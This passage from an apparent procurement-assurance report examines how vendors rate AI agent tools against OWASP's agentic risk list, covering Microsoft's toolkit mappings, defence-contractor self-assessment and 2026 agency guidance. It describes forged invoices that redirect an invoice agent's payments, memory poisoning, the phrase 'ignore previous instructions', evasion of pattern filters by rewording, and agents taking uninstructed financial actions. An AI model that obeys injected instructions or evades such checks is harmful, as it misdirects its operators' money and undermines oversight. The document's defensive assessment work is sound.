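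Microsoft's *OWASP MCP Top 10*, another self-assessment from April, puts the screen on which a user gives consent outside the toolkit's scope. Perhaps the toolkit can hold a payment until an approval arrives but leaves the customer to build the screen where a clerk sees the account number and clicks "approve". This would reconcile the two ratings, although Microsoft's statement that the toolkit has no built-in approval workflows would then be too strong. The manufacturer can simply ask the vendor to show it a held payment and the screen on which the clerk releases it.

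For ASI06, Microsoft leaves out both of the controls it had cited in March, so a difference in components is again plausible. But "Partial" seems the better rating even with those controls. In the earlier example, a forged email led the agent to note in its memory that a supplier had changed banks. The agent is allowed to write to its own memory, so access rules would allow the note. A tamper-evident log would record the note and show that nobody had altered it since. Comparing the claim across several models could help, but it can't establish which account is correct without the supplier's real records.

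For ASI04, the difference looks like one of judgement. The inventory in the March mapping is an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models, datasets and packages that an agent depends on. Microsoft names only a specification document as the component that implements it. A specification is evidence that somebody planned the inventory, but a buyer needs to know whether the software produces one. In April Microsoft stated that the toolkit does not generate an inventory of software packages or scan them for known vulnerabilities, and recommended GitHub's tools instead.

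Readers could also misread this row because Siddique's launch post mentions automated vulnerability scanning. That scanning covers the toolkit's own code, so it makes the toolkit safer to install but doesn't make the other packages in the invoice agent any safer.

Neither control would have fully dealt with the tampered LiteLLM package from the previous section. With an inventory, the manufacturer could have quickly found out whether it was affected, but only after the installation. The list of permitted tools, as Microsoft describes it, works by tool identifier, so a permitted add-on that reads PDFs would presumably keep its permission after an update that makes it swap account numbers.

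### An eleventh risk that OWASP did not list

The extra item in the April mapping is "ASI11 Agent Untraceability", which concerns agents whose actions leave no adequate logs. OWASP announced ten risks in December 2025 and does not seem to have added an eleventh. Microsoft's own mappings from March and May also have ten.

The item probably comes from a different list. Precize's *Top 10 threats and mitigation for AI Agents* (2024), a community project that set out to create an OWASP Top 10 for agents, includes "AAI011: Agent Untraceability". In April 2026 a contributor to the toolkit, jackbatzner (2026), proposed *docs*, an addition to its documentation that used Precize's identifiers. He believed they were OWASP's official ones and reported that all ten matched the OWASP project exactly. He later realised he had used the wrong project and sent a corrected version to OWASP. Siddique then merged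 his work with another draft to make the April mapping. The title of Precize's item may have survived the merger with a new number, though no record proves it.

Untraceability should not count towards a score against OWASP's list, though it is a sensible concern and an auditor of the invoice agent would want good logs. Microsoft rated it "Full", which raises the share of full ratings only slightly, from 70% to 73%. A vendor that added several risks of its own choosing could raise its score much further. A buyer can catch this in a few minutes by comparing the vendor's risk identifiers with OWASP's.

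### The evidence behind "Full"

The mappings differ on three risks. Microsoft rated the other seven highly both times, and those ratings deserve the same scrutiny. The best first question is whether the control would stop the risk if it worked perfectly. Three of the April ratings do badly on this test.

For ASI01, goal hijacking, Microsoft cites a filter that checks each incoming message against a list of forbidden text patterns before the message reaches the language model. Such a filter can catch a phrase like "ignore previous instructions", but the criminal's forged invoice contains no such phrase. It has a line stating that the supplier's bank details have changed. Honest suppliers write the same line when they change banks, so a pattern that blocked the forgery would also block their invoices.

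Attackers can also study the patterns. Microsoft reports that outside researchers worked out its blocked-pattern lists from the source code, and it now recommends loading the patterns from a separate file. That helps customers who write their own patterns and keep them private much more than those who use the starter rules that come with the public code.

In its MCP mapping from the same month, Microsoft rates pattern matching only "Partial" as a defense against planted instructions. It explains that attackers can get past the patterns by encoding, splitting or rewording their instructions, and that a full solution would have to distinguish data from instructions. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning. Microsoft nonetheless rates the same technique "Full" for ASI01, which is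 hard to reconcile with either document.

Siddique's launch post describes a different control for this risk, a classifier that classifies the intent behind an action. It could catch reworded instructions that a fixed pattern would miss. But Microsoft does not mention it under ASI01 in April, and the MCP mapping lists an intent classifier as a planned improvement. The manufacturer should ask whether the version it would use includes one.

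The toolkit's better defence against a hijacked agent is to block forbidden actions. In an example from the March mapping, an agent with read-only permission tries to delete a database, and the toolkit blocks the attempt. This works however the attacker worded the instruction. But it does not help much with the invoice agent, because scheduling payments is that agent's job and a payment to a criminal is the same kind of action as any other payment. Microsoft gives a similar example on its limitations page, in which an agent that is allowed to read a customer database and post to Slack could publish the customer list.

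A rule about the contents of a payment could fill this gap. The May mapping lists one called "asi09-trust-payment-redirection" in all three of the toolkit's starter packs, including the one for financial services. Microsoft gives the rule's name and the component that runs it, but not what the rule checks for. The manufacturer would have to read the rule and then find out whether it would have stopped the forged invoice.

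The April mapping's main control for ASI03, identity and privilege abuse, is software that removes personal data from messages. Microsoft describes the risk as agents gaining privileges beyond their role, "exposing sensitive data". Redaction helps only with the exposure. An agent that found the finance director's login token could release a payment without disclosing anyone's personal data. The summary table also mentions role-based access rules, which are relevant, but the detailed entry and its code links cover only redaction.

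The March mapping has a much better match. Microsoft describes giving each agent a cryptographic identity with a set of permissions attached, and an agent can pass only some of its own permissions to another. Even this would not solve the leftover token problem, because the toolkit, as Microsoft concedes, does not track which tokens an agent holds or revoke them between tasks in the same session.

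For ASI05, unexpected code execution, Microsoft relies on static checks, which examine the developers' source code without running it. They look for unsafe loading of stored Python objects and for two commands that run text as code. The checks are worth having because these are common causes of break-ins. But in the earlier example, the invoice agent downloads a "file converter" from a supplier's website and runs it. The checks couldn't have examined that program because it wasn't on the manufacturer's system when they ran.

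Here too, the March mapping has the more suitable control, a restricted environment with limits on processor time and memory. Microsoft points out that the toolkit works at the application level and does not isolate programs through the operating system or hardware. It recommends containers to catch escape attempts. The manufacturer or its vendor would have to provide the containers.

The April mapping discloses gaps more fully, but the March mapping describes better controls for ASI03 and ASI05. The toolkit may therefore be stronger on these two risks than the April evidence suggests, and weaker on ASI01 than either rating suggests.

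In the April mapping, Microsoft cites the same static code-checking program as evidence for ten of the eleven risks, and for ASI05 and ASI09 it cites nothing else. For most of these risks, the program warns developers that their code lacks a safeguard. Under ASI08, for example, it warns them if there is no circuit breaker, the mechanism that cuts off a failing agent, but they still have to add one.

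Microsoft's published mapping never defines "Full" or "Partial", although an automated reviewer had asked jackbatzner to clarify what partial coverage meant in his draft. If "Full" meant that the toolkit has some working control, ASI04 would also qualify, because the list of permitted tools presumably works. If it meant that Microsoft knows of no important gap, ASI01 and ASI03 would not qualify, because of what Microsoft wrote on its limitations page. No single definition seems to produce all eleven ratings.

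### Verification functions that always returned true

At the end of the April mapping, Microsoft lists lessons from building the toolkit. One is that two incidents traced back to verification functions that always returned true. Programmers often write such placeholders, called stubs, so they can get the rest of a program working first. If nobody replaces the stub, a function that should check another agent's identity approves every agent, including an impostor. Microsoft doesn't date the incidents or describe the damage. Its reviewing program now flags such stubs as critical.

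Buyers should remember these incidents when a vendor offers a link to code as proof. For ASI07, Microsoft links to the file that contains the identity check. The link would look the same if the function in that file approved everyone. Someone has to read the function or, better, present a false identity and confirm that the toolkit rejects it.

Even a properly written function has nothing to enforce if the developer forgets to load any rules. The toolkit then lets every action through, while the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". Microsoft credits the discovery to Periculo, which had tested the toolkit from outside. In the March mapping, Microsoft had described the rule-checking engine as denying actions by default. It does so in strict mode and with the starter packs, but an installation with no rules allows every action. The toolkit's "agt audit" command checks which rules are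 loaded and looks for permissive defaults. The manufacturer could ask the vendor to run it on the live system and send the output.

Under ASI09, Microsoft writes that the logs let reviewers verify what the agent actually did. On its limitations page, however, it explains that they record what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but do not verify the result outside the toolkit. A log entry could show that the invoice agent's payment was authorised even if the bank then rejected it, so an assessor would still need the bank's records.

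### What Microsoft does well

Almost every criticism above depends on something that Microsoft chose to publish. A typical sales table has no disclaimer, and a buyer who doubts it has nothing to look up. In the April mapping, Microsoft names the files and often the functions behind each rating. It also describes what is missing for each of the three partial ratings and suggests a remedy. The manufacturer may find these lines the most useful in the mapping, because it can start looking for a package scanner and an approval screen straight away.

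The limitations page is even better, and Microsoft credits outside organisations with finding several of the problems listed there. In its index of mappings, Microsoft also invites readers to report any mismatch between a claimed control and the code.

It is less clear how quickly anyone would act on such a report. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, counts 265 open issues and notes that one maintainer does most of the work. Popular projects attract many reports, and some of these may be feature requests, so the number alone is not damning. But a company that relies on the toolkit for payments should have a plan for fixing a serious fault itself.

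### Lakera and Palo Alto Networks

Lakera, which sells security software for AI, presents each of the ten risks in its *Security Framework Coverage* as a table row with three columns, rather than giving a verdict such as "Covered". One column lists what the product does while the agent is running, another lists the weaknesses it can find in the agent's setup, and the third, headed "Your architecture", lists what the customer has to supply. The customer's column has an entry in all ten rows, but Lakera leaves one of its own two columns blank in six of them.

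This layout shows what the customer has to do itself, which Microsoft's summaries leave unclear. For ASI09, a manufacturer reading Lakera's table would see immediately that it has to arrange its own human oversight. For ASI07, Lakera notes that it covers the risk only indirectly, by inspecting message content, and that the customer has to secure the channel between the agents. Lakera also marks two features as planned.

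The table has weaknesses too. Lakera links to no code or test results, so a buyer can learn what the product is supposed to do but not how well it does it. Five of the ten rows include the same defence, a feature that detects when an agent deviates dangerously from its task. All the protection during operation currently works through Lakera's programming interface. If the invoice agent's developers send emails through it but forget the text of PDF attachments, Lakera can't inspect the forged invoice. Lakera says a blank cell means that a layer is "not the primary place" for that risk, so a buyer can't tell from the cell whether the layer offers any protection.

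The claim in Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* (2025) is broader and harder to check. On 10 December 2025 the company wrote that it provides "mitigation coverage" across all ten risks, but its table details only four, as representative examples. The table still has the draft name for ASI06, "Memory & Context Injection".

One of the four examples is an invoice-processing agent that an attacker tricks into emailing sensitive documents to an outsider. Palo Alto Networks lists several controls against this, including validating and authorising "every high-impact tool action". The manufacturer needs to know whether the product or the customer classifies actions as high-impact. If the product does, the manufacturer also needs to know whether sending an email qualifies. If the customer does, the manufacturer has to do the classifying, and that task belongs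 in a column like Lakera's.

Palo Alto Networks may support its claim about the other six risks in its longer *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, which it says outlines each class of threat and how its product protects against it. A buyer should ask for the guide before judging the claim, and then read it in the same way as Microsoft's mappings.

### A procedure for any mapping

Reading every row this closely takes time, so a buyer should start with the risks that could harm it most. For the invoice agent, these are probably ASI01, ASI03 and ASI09. A row that fails one of the steps below may still describe a useful control, but the buyer should not count the risk as covered until the vendor fixes the problem.

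1. Establish the scope. Find out which product, packages and programming language the rating applies to, and whether you will run the same ones. In its MCP mapping, Microsoft rates command injection "Covered" for the toolkit as a whole but only partially covered in each of the five programming languages, because the overall rating includes separate services.
2. Check the version of the risk list. Compare the identifiers and names with OWASP's published list. An ASI11 or a name from the draft means that the vendor used some other source, at least in part.
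3. Get a definition of "covered". Ask the vendor for one sentence that explains the word, then apply it to every row. If some ratings don't follow from the definition, ask why.
4. Test the fit between control and risk on paper. Write down one specific attack on your own agent, such as the invoice with changed bank details. Assume that the control works perfectly and ask whether the attack would still succeed. If it would, better evidence about the control won't rescue the row.
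5. Look at the evidence. A specification describes a plan, and a link to code shows that a function exists. Ask for the record of a test in which the control had to refuse something. If the same control appears in several rows, count it once.
6. Write down your own share. List everything that the control needs from you, such as loaded rules, an approval screen, containers or a clerk who phones the supplier, and put a named person next to each. If the vendor's table has no column for this, add one.
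7. Check the date. Note when the vendor last updated the mapping and which release of the product it describes. Then search the vendor's site for a newer mapping and for any page on known limitations, and repeat the search when the product changes.

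## How far a self-assessment should raise confidence

Suppose the invoice agent's vendor has fixed its mapping by defining "covered", applying the definition to every row and listing what the manufacturer has to do itself. The manufacturer still has only the vendor's word, and the vendor wants to sell it the agent. How much the table should raise the manufacturer's confidence depends partly on the vendor's honesty, but mostly on how many vendors with weak controls would have sent the same table.

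### The case for self-assessment

Vendors know their own products best. The invoice agent's engineers wrote its prompts, chose its tools and watched it fail in tests before release, whereas an outside assessor might have a few weeks to learn all this. Some faults would probably never come to light unless the vendor disclosed them. Microsoft, for example, drew on its own experience of building the toolkit to describe two incidents involving verification functions that always returned true.

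A vendor can also repeat its tests at every release, since rerunning existing tests is usually affordable even for a small company. An outside assessor's report describes one version of the agent, which the vendor may have replaced by the time the manufacturer reads the report.

A signed assessment also creates liability. A director who signs a statement that the agent never pays an unapproved account has a good reason to ask the engineers whether it is true. If the statement is false, the manufacturer can rely on it in court.

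Even an incomplete self-assessment can start a useful conversation. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the GovAI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions that US state and local governments put to AI vendors, in *Disclosure or Marketing?*. They interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies and analysed 39 completed forms. One official described a vendor that gave imperfect answers but did its best, because it knew the exercise "wasn't a 'gotcha'". Officials can also follow up on a vague answer, for instance by asking what a vendor's "mandatory human review process" consists of.

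These are good reasons to want every vendor to assess its own product. But they mostly concern what the vendor can find out, and the manufacturer sees only what the vendor chooses to write down.

### The supplier's declaration of conformity

The formal version of a self-assessment is the supplier's declaration of conformity, for which ISO and IEC published a two-part standard, ISO/IEC 17050, in 2004. The supplier identifies itself and the product, and states exactly which standards or other requirements the product meets. It also signs and dates the declaration and notes any limits on its validity. Under the second part of the standard, the supplier keeps a file of supporting documents, including a description of the product and the methods and results of its tests. The declaration is still first-party even if an outside laboratory ran the tests.

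Regulators accept self-declarations of compliance for many products. In the United States, for example, the maker of a computer monitor can declare that the monitor meets the Federal Communications Commission's limits on radio interference. EU product law has a similar procedure, called internal control.

Several conditions make this arrangement reasonable for monitors. The risk is low, because a faulty monitor mainly interferes with radio reception. The Commission generally requires outside certification for phones and other devices that transmit deliberately. The standard is also precise enough that two competent laboratories should agree on whether a monitor passes: between 30 and 88 MHz, a monitor for home use may emit at most 100 microvolts per metre at a distance of three metres. The maker must keep its test records, and the Commission can demand them or a sample of the product. It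 can also fine companies that break the rules.

The invoice agent meets few of these conditions. It can send the manufacturer's money to a criminal, so the risk is not low. OWASP's list has no pass threshold, so the vendor has no precise requirement to declare against. The vendor could keep a good evidence file, but no authority routinely samples and tests invoice agents. Any penalty would depend largely on the contract.

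### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose 100 of 200 invoice-agent vendors have controls that reliably stop a forged invoice. Before the manufacturer reads anything, it cannot tell whether its own vendor is one of them, so it gives that vendor a 50% chance of having effective controls.

Suppose nearly all the vendors with effective controls, 95 of them, declare full coverage. Suppose 80 vendors without effective controls declare it too, some because they are dishonest but many because they tested too little or interpreted "coverage" loosely. The manufacturer then has 175 declarations, 95 of them from vendors with effective controls, so a declaration of full coverage should raise its confidence that a vendor's controls are effective from 50% to about 54% (95/175).

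Now suppose an independent tester tries forged invoices on all 200 agents, and 90 of those with effective controls pass, but only 10 of those without. Of the 100 agents that pass, 90 have effective controls, so a pass raises the manufacturer's confidence from 50% to 90%. If the vendor has also made the declaration, and the two pieces of evidence are otherwise independent, confidence rises only to about 91%.

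A piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a vendor is good by a ratio, which is how often good vendors produce that evidence divided by how often bad ones do. The ratio is about 1.2 for the declaration (0.95/0.80) and 9 for the test (0.90/0.10). Good vendors already make the declaration almost every time, so it can become much more informative only if fewer bad vendors make it.

| Bad vendors that declare full coverage, out of 100 | Chance that a vendor that declares has effective controls |
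|---|---|
| 80 | 54% |
| 40 | 70% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 10 | 90% |

In the last row, a vendor's declaration raises confidence as much as the independent test. But an independent tester who used only well-known attacks might pass 60 of the bad agents, and a pass would then raise confidence only to 60% (90/150). Independence helps by making a false pass less likely, and it helps less if the assessor wants to keep the vendor as a client.

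A vendor's silence can be more informative than a declaration. In the original example, only 5 vendors with effective controls and 20 without them stay silent, so silence lowers the chance that a vendor's controls are effective from 50% to 20%. This depends on vendors with effective controls nearly always declaring, which those selling AI agents do not yet do.

A bad vendor is less likely to make a declaration if the claim is narrow enough to be plainly false, if the vendor has to show its test records, if someone may check, or if a false statement would cost it money. Easier paperwork makes a declaration more likely. In TechRadar's *If an AI agent is attesting your controls, who's attesting the agent?*, a director at the compliance company Vanta warns that AI can automate the appearance of control as easily as the control itself. A vendor can now have a language model fill in a ten-row table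 in minutes, whatever its product does.

### Defence suppliers that score themselves

The US military has tried self-assessment on a large scale, with much more precise requirements than any agent vendor has. Suppliers that handle sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements, which NIST publishes as SP 800-171. Each supplier scores itself and reports the result to the government. The maximum score is 110, but each unmet requirement can lower it by up to five points, so a company with many gaps can score below zero.

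According to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), a final rule on how suppliers must prove their security, the department relied for years on suppliers' own statements that they met the requirements. Since November 2020 it has required suppliers to submit scores and reserved the right to send assessors, with full access to a supplier's buildings, systems and staff. By October 2024 government assessors had examined 357 organisations. The department estimated that 8,350 medium and large organisations would need an outside assessment under the new programme.

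The department's inspector general (DoD OIG) issued five reports between 2018 and 2023 on contractors' inconsistent implementation of the requirements. One of them, *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), covered nine contractors, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, and the failings included not scanning networks for weaknesses and not fixing serious ones. In a later audit, the DoD OIG found that five contractors used no automated controls to restrict removable media, such as USB sticks, and one had no incident response plan. It blamed contracting officers for not verifying whether the contractors complied.

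The audits show that some contractors broke rules they had agreed to follow, but not how far the average self-reported score exceeds the true one. One figure that seems to answer this question is unreliable. In a press release, HCRS (2023), a company offering to help contractors comply, wrote that audits had found errors at 75% of contractors that claimed to meet every requirement. HCRS attributed the figure to another company, FutureFeed, and overstated it in the headline as 75% of all government contractors. Even if the original figure is right, the audited companies may not have been typical, so it is not a sound basis for estimating how many agent vendors' self-assessments are wrong.

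More encouragingly, surveys suggest that some companies admit shortcomings in their self-assessments. The research company Merrill surveyed 302 defence contractors in 2026 for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services. According to Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026), their average self-reported score was 51 out of 110, up from 33 a year earlier, and before 2025 the average had never been positive. These companies were telling their most important customer that they fell well short of its requirements, whereas Microsoft's March mapping marked all ten risks as "Covered". A graded scale, a customer that can inspect and a legal penalty for false scores probably all contribute to the difference.

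MeriTalk (2026), a US government technology news site, reports that the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026. The department had planned to start requiring outside assessments in November 2026, so companies may have examined their own security more closely once they expected an outside check. The survey can't confirm this, and its sponsor benefits when contractors doubt their scores.

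Another 2026 survey seems to contradict it. MeriTalk reports that 96% of respondents were confident that their score would hold up under review. The question was different, and "confident" is a lower bar than "very confident", which could explain some of the gap. But only 60% of the same respondents had a current score on file, so at least 36% were confident without one. People can feel sure of results they haven't recently checked, so a vendor's sincere confidence in its own product is weak evidence.

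### Penalties for a false score

Under the US False Claims Act, the government can recover money from companies that knowingly make false claims for payment. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that the companies lacked required security plans for long periods and submitted inaccurate assessments. It did not allege any specific cyberattack or data breach. The settlement did not prove the allegations, but it shows other suppliers that an inaccurate assessment may be expensive even if no harm follows.

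The penalty also came slowly, in a settlement more than eight years after the alleged false claims began in January 2018. But the manufacturer could lose its money in an afternoon if an invoice agent's controls are weak.

A private manufacturer cannot count on this law, because it covers only claims on government money. The manufacturer would have to sue over a broken contract or a misleading statement, and the vendor could argue that a table on its website was never part of the contract. The manufacturer should therefore attach the mapping to the contract and have the vendor warrant the most important rows, which the vendor's lawyers will probably then read much more carefully than its marketing staff did.

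### Why the Pentagon paused outside assessments

The department announced CMMC in 2019 to move away from what it called "self-attestation". At the middle of CMMC's three levels, some suppliers could still assess themselves, while others had to hire an approved outside assessor. Both groups had to meet the same 110 requirements, so they differed only in who checked them.

An outside assessment was valid for three years, provided the supplier affirmed every year that it still complied. Even with an outside certificate, assurance would therefore have rested on the supplier's own word for most of that period. A three-year certificate for an invoice agent would depend even more on the vendor's own statements, because the agent's model might change every few months.

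Outside assessors were also scarce. The department expected them to complete only 135 certification assessments in the first year, rising to 4,452 in the fourth. On 13 July 2026 it suspended the next phase of the programme, which would have made these assessments a condition of many contracts. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) reports that small suppliers had complained of long waits and of compliance costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that some were reconsidering defence work. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026) explains that self-assessments and selected government-led assessments continued. In September the department told contracting officers to remove the third-party requirement from existing contracts.

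The cost figures support the suppliers, but self-assessment is still expensive. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* gives an estimated cost for a small business of $593,800 with an outside assessor and about $388,600 with a self-assessment. If the two groups of businesses are comparable, self-assessment saves about a third. Most of the remaining cost presumably goes on meeting and documenting the requirements, which suppliers must do either way.

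Officials justified the pause by citing cost and administrative burden, not evidence that self-reported scores were accurate. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also criticised compliance checks in general because they capture only a point in time and do not amount to security. That criticism also applies to self-assessments, unless the company repeats them often.

The pause was still in place on 18 November, when small contractors testified to Congress. One of them, Lyndon Lattie, runs a five-person company that had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, an outside assessment and any fixes. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that he nonetheless opposed lowering the standard. He wanted the department to focus it on the information that needs protection, so that fewer companies would face the cost.

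The manufacturer could apply the same idea to the invoice agent. An outside assessment of all ten OWASP risks might cost more than the agent saves. A test of whether forged invoices can redirect a payment would be much smaller and would cover the failure the manufacturer fears most.

### Hiring algorithms in New York

Independent assessment also has limits when the law leaves too much unspecified. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get an independent bias audit of any automated tool they use for hiring decisions. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), of the auditing company Eticas.ai, describe trying to automate the law's minimum set of bias tests. They found problems with the law's metrics, its data requirements and the range of people it covers.

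The city left many other decisions to the auditor, including, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may even exclude data from particular periods if they disclose the choice. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same tool, much as two assessors could when using OWASP's list.

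Employers also have to judge whether the law covers their software. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has decided it doesn't apply. Wright and colleagues, who studied employers' compliance in 2024, called this "null compliance". A buyer of AI agents faces a similar problem when a vendor marks a risk as "not applicable", and should ask for the reason in writing.

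### What AI vendors disclose

So few developers of AI agents publish safety test results that their absence is weak evidence about any one vendor. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of its 30 agents, and no public information about third-party testing for 23. The researchers could document third-party testing for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. They relied on public information and ran no tests. They gave each company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four sent substantive comments. Some developers with no published results may have tested thoroughly and kept the results private.

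The gaps were largest for enterprise agents, the group most like the invoice agent. About 66% of their safety entries were blank, compared with 44% for chat products. Yet 25 of the 30 agents had at least one documented compliance standard. Enterprise vendors tend to present safety as compliance and data security, so a buyer may receive a certificate for the company's information security and nothing about how the agent behaves. HubSpot, for instance, had an outside company try to break into its agent platform but published neither the method nor the results.

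Asking vendors directly produces more text but not always more evidence. Of the 39 forms that Kuehnert and colleagues analysed, 21 contained no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure without giving a number. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which is hard to interpret without knowing what the test contained. No vendor used a publicly available dataset. Vendors were much better at describing what their products were for, perhaps because many treated the form as advertising, including one that told the researchers it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its answers.

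Many of these products were not agents, and the forms were voluntary. But vendors said in interviews that legal risk and competition affected how much they were willing to disclose, especially because the completed forms could become public. Heavier penalties for false declarations might therefore lead to vaguer claims as well as fewer false ones. A buyer can reduce this problem by asking the vendor for a short, signed public statement and for access to the detailed test records under a confidentiality agreement.

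### What carries over to agents

The defence suppliers' experience suggests that a precise standard isn't enough when nobody checks. Agent vendors have a less precise standard and are usually checked even less, so a buyer has little reason to expect them to do better.

We can't infer the size of the problem for the invoice agent from defence suppliers, because a defence supplier scores its own network, which it can inspect, whereas the agent's vendor usually can't inspect the manufacturer's setup. The vendor should therefore sign for how the control works, and the manufacturer for the control's settings.

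A network requirement such as restricting removable media is fairly easy to check and tends to stay in place once set up. An agent's resistance to forged invoices is measured as a rate over repeated attempts, and that rate can change as soon as the model does. A useful declaration would therefore give the number of attempts and failures, name the model and settings tested, and lapse when either the model or the settings change.

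For the invoice agent, the manufacturer could ask the vendor to sign a statement: "In 500 attempts with forged invoices that contained new bank details, version 4.2 scheduled no payment to an account that staff had not approved." The contract should let the manufacturer see the test records and repeat the test unannounced with its own forgeries. A vendor with weak controls would find such a statement much riskier to sign than a table with ten ticks. If the vendor refuses, the manufacturer should ask why and, unless the reason is good, treat the original mapping as marketing.

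## Turning guidance on agents into requirements that can be tested

The manufacturer could word the statement about forged invoices itself because it knows exactly what it fears. For other risks, borrowing a requirement that an official body has already written would be easier. Agencies and standards bodies published a good deal about AI agents in 2026, but nearly all of it is advice for organisations in general, and an assessor cannot fail a product for not following advice. Someone has to make and defend several decisions to turn a piece of that advice into a testable requirement.

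### What agencies and standards bodies have published

NIST has published the most. On 17 February 2026 its AI centre, then called CAISI, launched a programme with three parts: standards led by industry, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST set no requirements in its announcement, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, but promised to publish guidelines later. It also intends its security evaluations to inform "consumer comparison" and the design of protocols, so the manufacturer might one day be able to compare agents without devising every test itself.

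NIST's work on identity has gone further. It concerns credentials, such as passwords or digital tokens, which an agent uses to prove its identity to other systems. In February NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which consisted largely of questions. NIST asked, for instance, whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task. It also asked how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' credentials, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

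*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on NIST's blog on 27 October after more than 600 responses, sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should step in when the stakes rise, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, so a vendor that already claims to meet all ten should have to explain how. NIST plans to publish a practice guide with example implementations.

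On 16 October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents, in NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The document uses "super intelligence", or SI, instead of the more common "AI" because a presidential order from September requires it. A commentary in the National Law Review points out that the agencies expressly do not offer the practices as compliance guidance, but predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably.

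The agencies define an "SI control incident" with unusual precision for a document of this kind, as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise limits set by its operator. Their examples include unauthorised financial transactions. Instructions from an attacker count as instructions, however, so an invoice agent that obeys a forged invoice has not caused a control incident. This exclusion matters to buyers because a vendor could truthfully report no control incidents in a year when its agent paid a dozen forged invoices. An agent that cancels one supplier's payment to free up cash for another has probably caused a control incident, if its operator had limited it to the invoice in hand. Assessors could still disagree about what is "significant", and the agencies leave severity scores to future work.

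The agencies also call on companies to work with independent external auditors and evaluators. More guidance on incidents involving agents is coming, but MeriTalk reports that NIST's road map for it has no deadlines.

The most concrete advice is in the six agencies' *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. They want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. They also want to prevent agents from writing to logs, a restriction that a tester could check in minutes. Two assessors would disagree about what satisfies much of the other advice, such as "robust input validation".

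The agencies describe the relevant standards as immature and warn that existing tests of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. They recommend OWASP's lists for threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system), which is a much more modest use than vendors make of them.

Singapore published its framework earlier than any of these, on 22 January, according to the government press release *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the government added industry feedback and case studies on 20 May. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes the framework as a best-practice guide. IMDA, the media authority that wrote it,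 asks organisations to test agents before deployment for overall accuracy, adherence to policy and use of tools, and to audit human oversight regularly. These are sensible things to measure, but an organisation still has to decide what level of accuracy is enough. Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* suggests comparing current practices with the framework to find gaps, which is probably the best use of it.

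Formal standards bodies would be the natural source of testable requirements, and three matter most here. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the international committee on AI. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI, not how a particular agent behaves. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 writes European standards to support the EU's AI Act, and ETSI is a European standards body for telecommunications and related technology. The six agencies' reading list includes ETSI's baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, which, judging by their title, cover AI in general. The list includes nothing from SC 42 or JTC 21, and no standard specific to agents from any of the three bodies.

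That list dates from May, and the agencies did not intend it as a survey of drafts. If a vendor claims to meet a forthcoming ISO or European standard on agents, the manufacturer should ask for the standard's number, the stage of the draft and a copy. Committees can change a requirement until they publish the standard, and an assessor cannot use a text without access to it.

| Publication | Date in 2026 | Status | Closest thing to a test |
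|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | 22 January, updated 20 May | Best-practice guide | Qualities to test before deployment, such as the use of tools |
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | 17 February | Programme of work, with voluntary guidelines planned | Security evaluations, still to come |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | 1 May | General guidance from six agencies | Advice that lacks only numbers and a procedure, such as credentials that expire with the job |
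| Ten practices of NIST, the NSA and CISA | 16 October | Voluntary | The definition of a control incident |
| NIST's ten design tenets | 27 October | Blog post, with a practice guide to follow | Principles that someone could convert one at a time |

### The parts of a testable requirement

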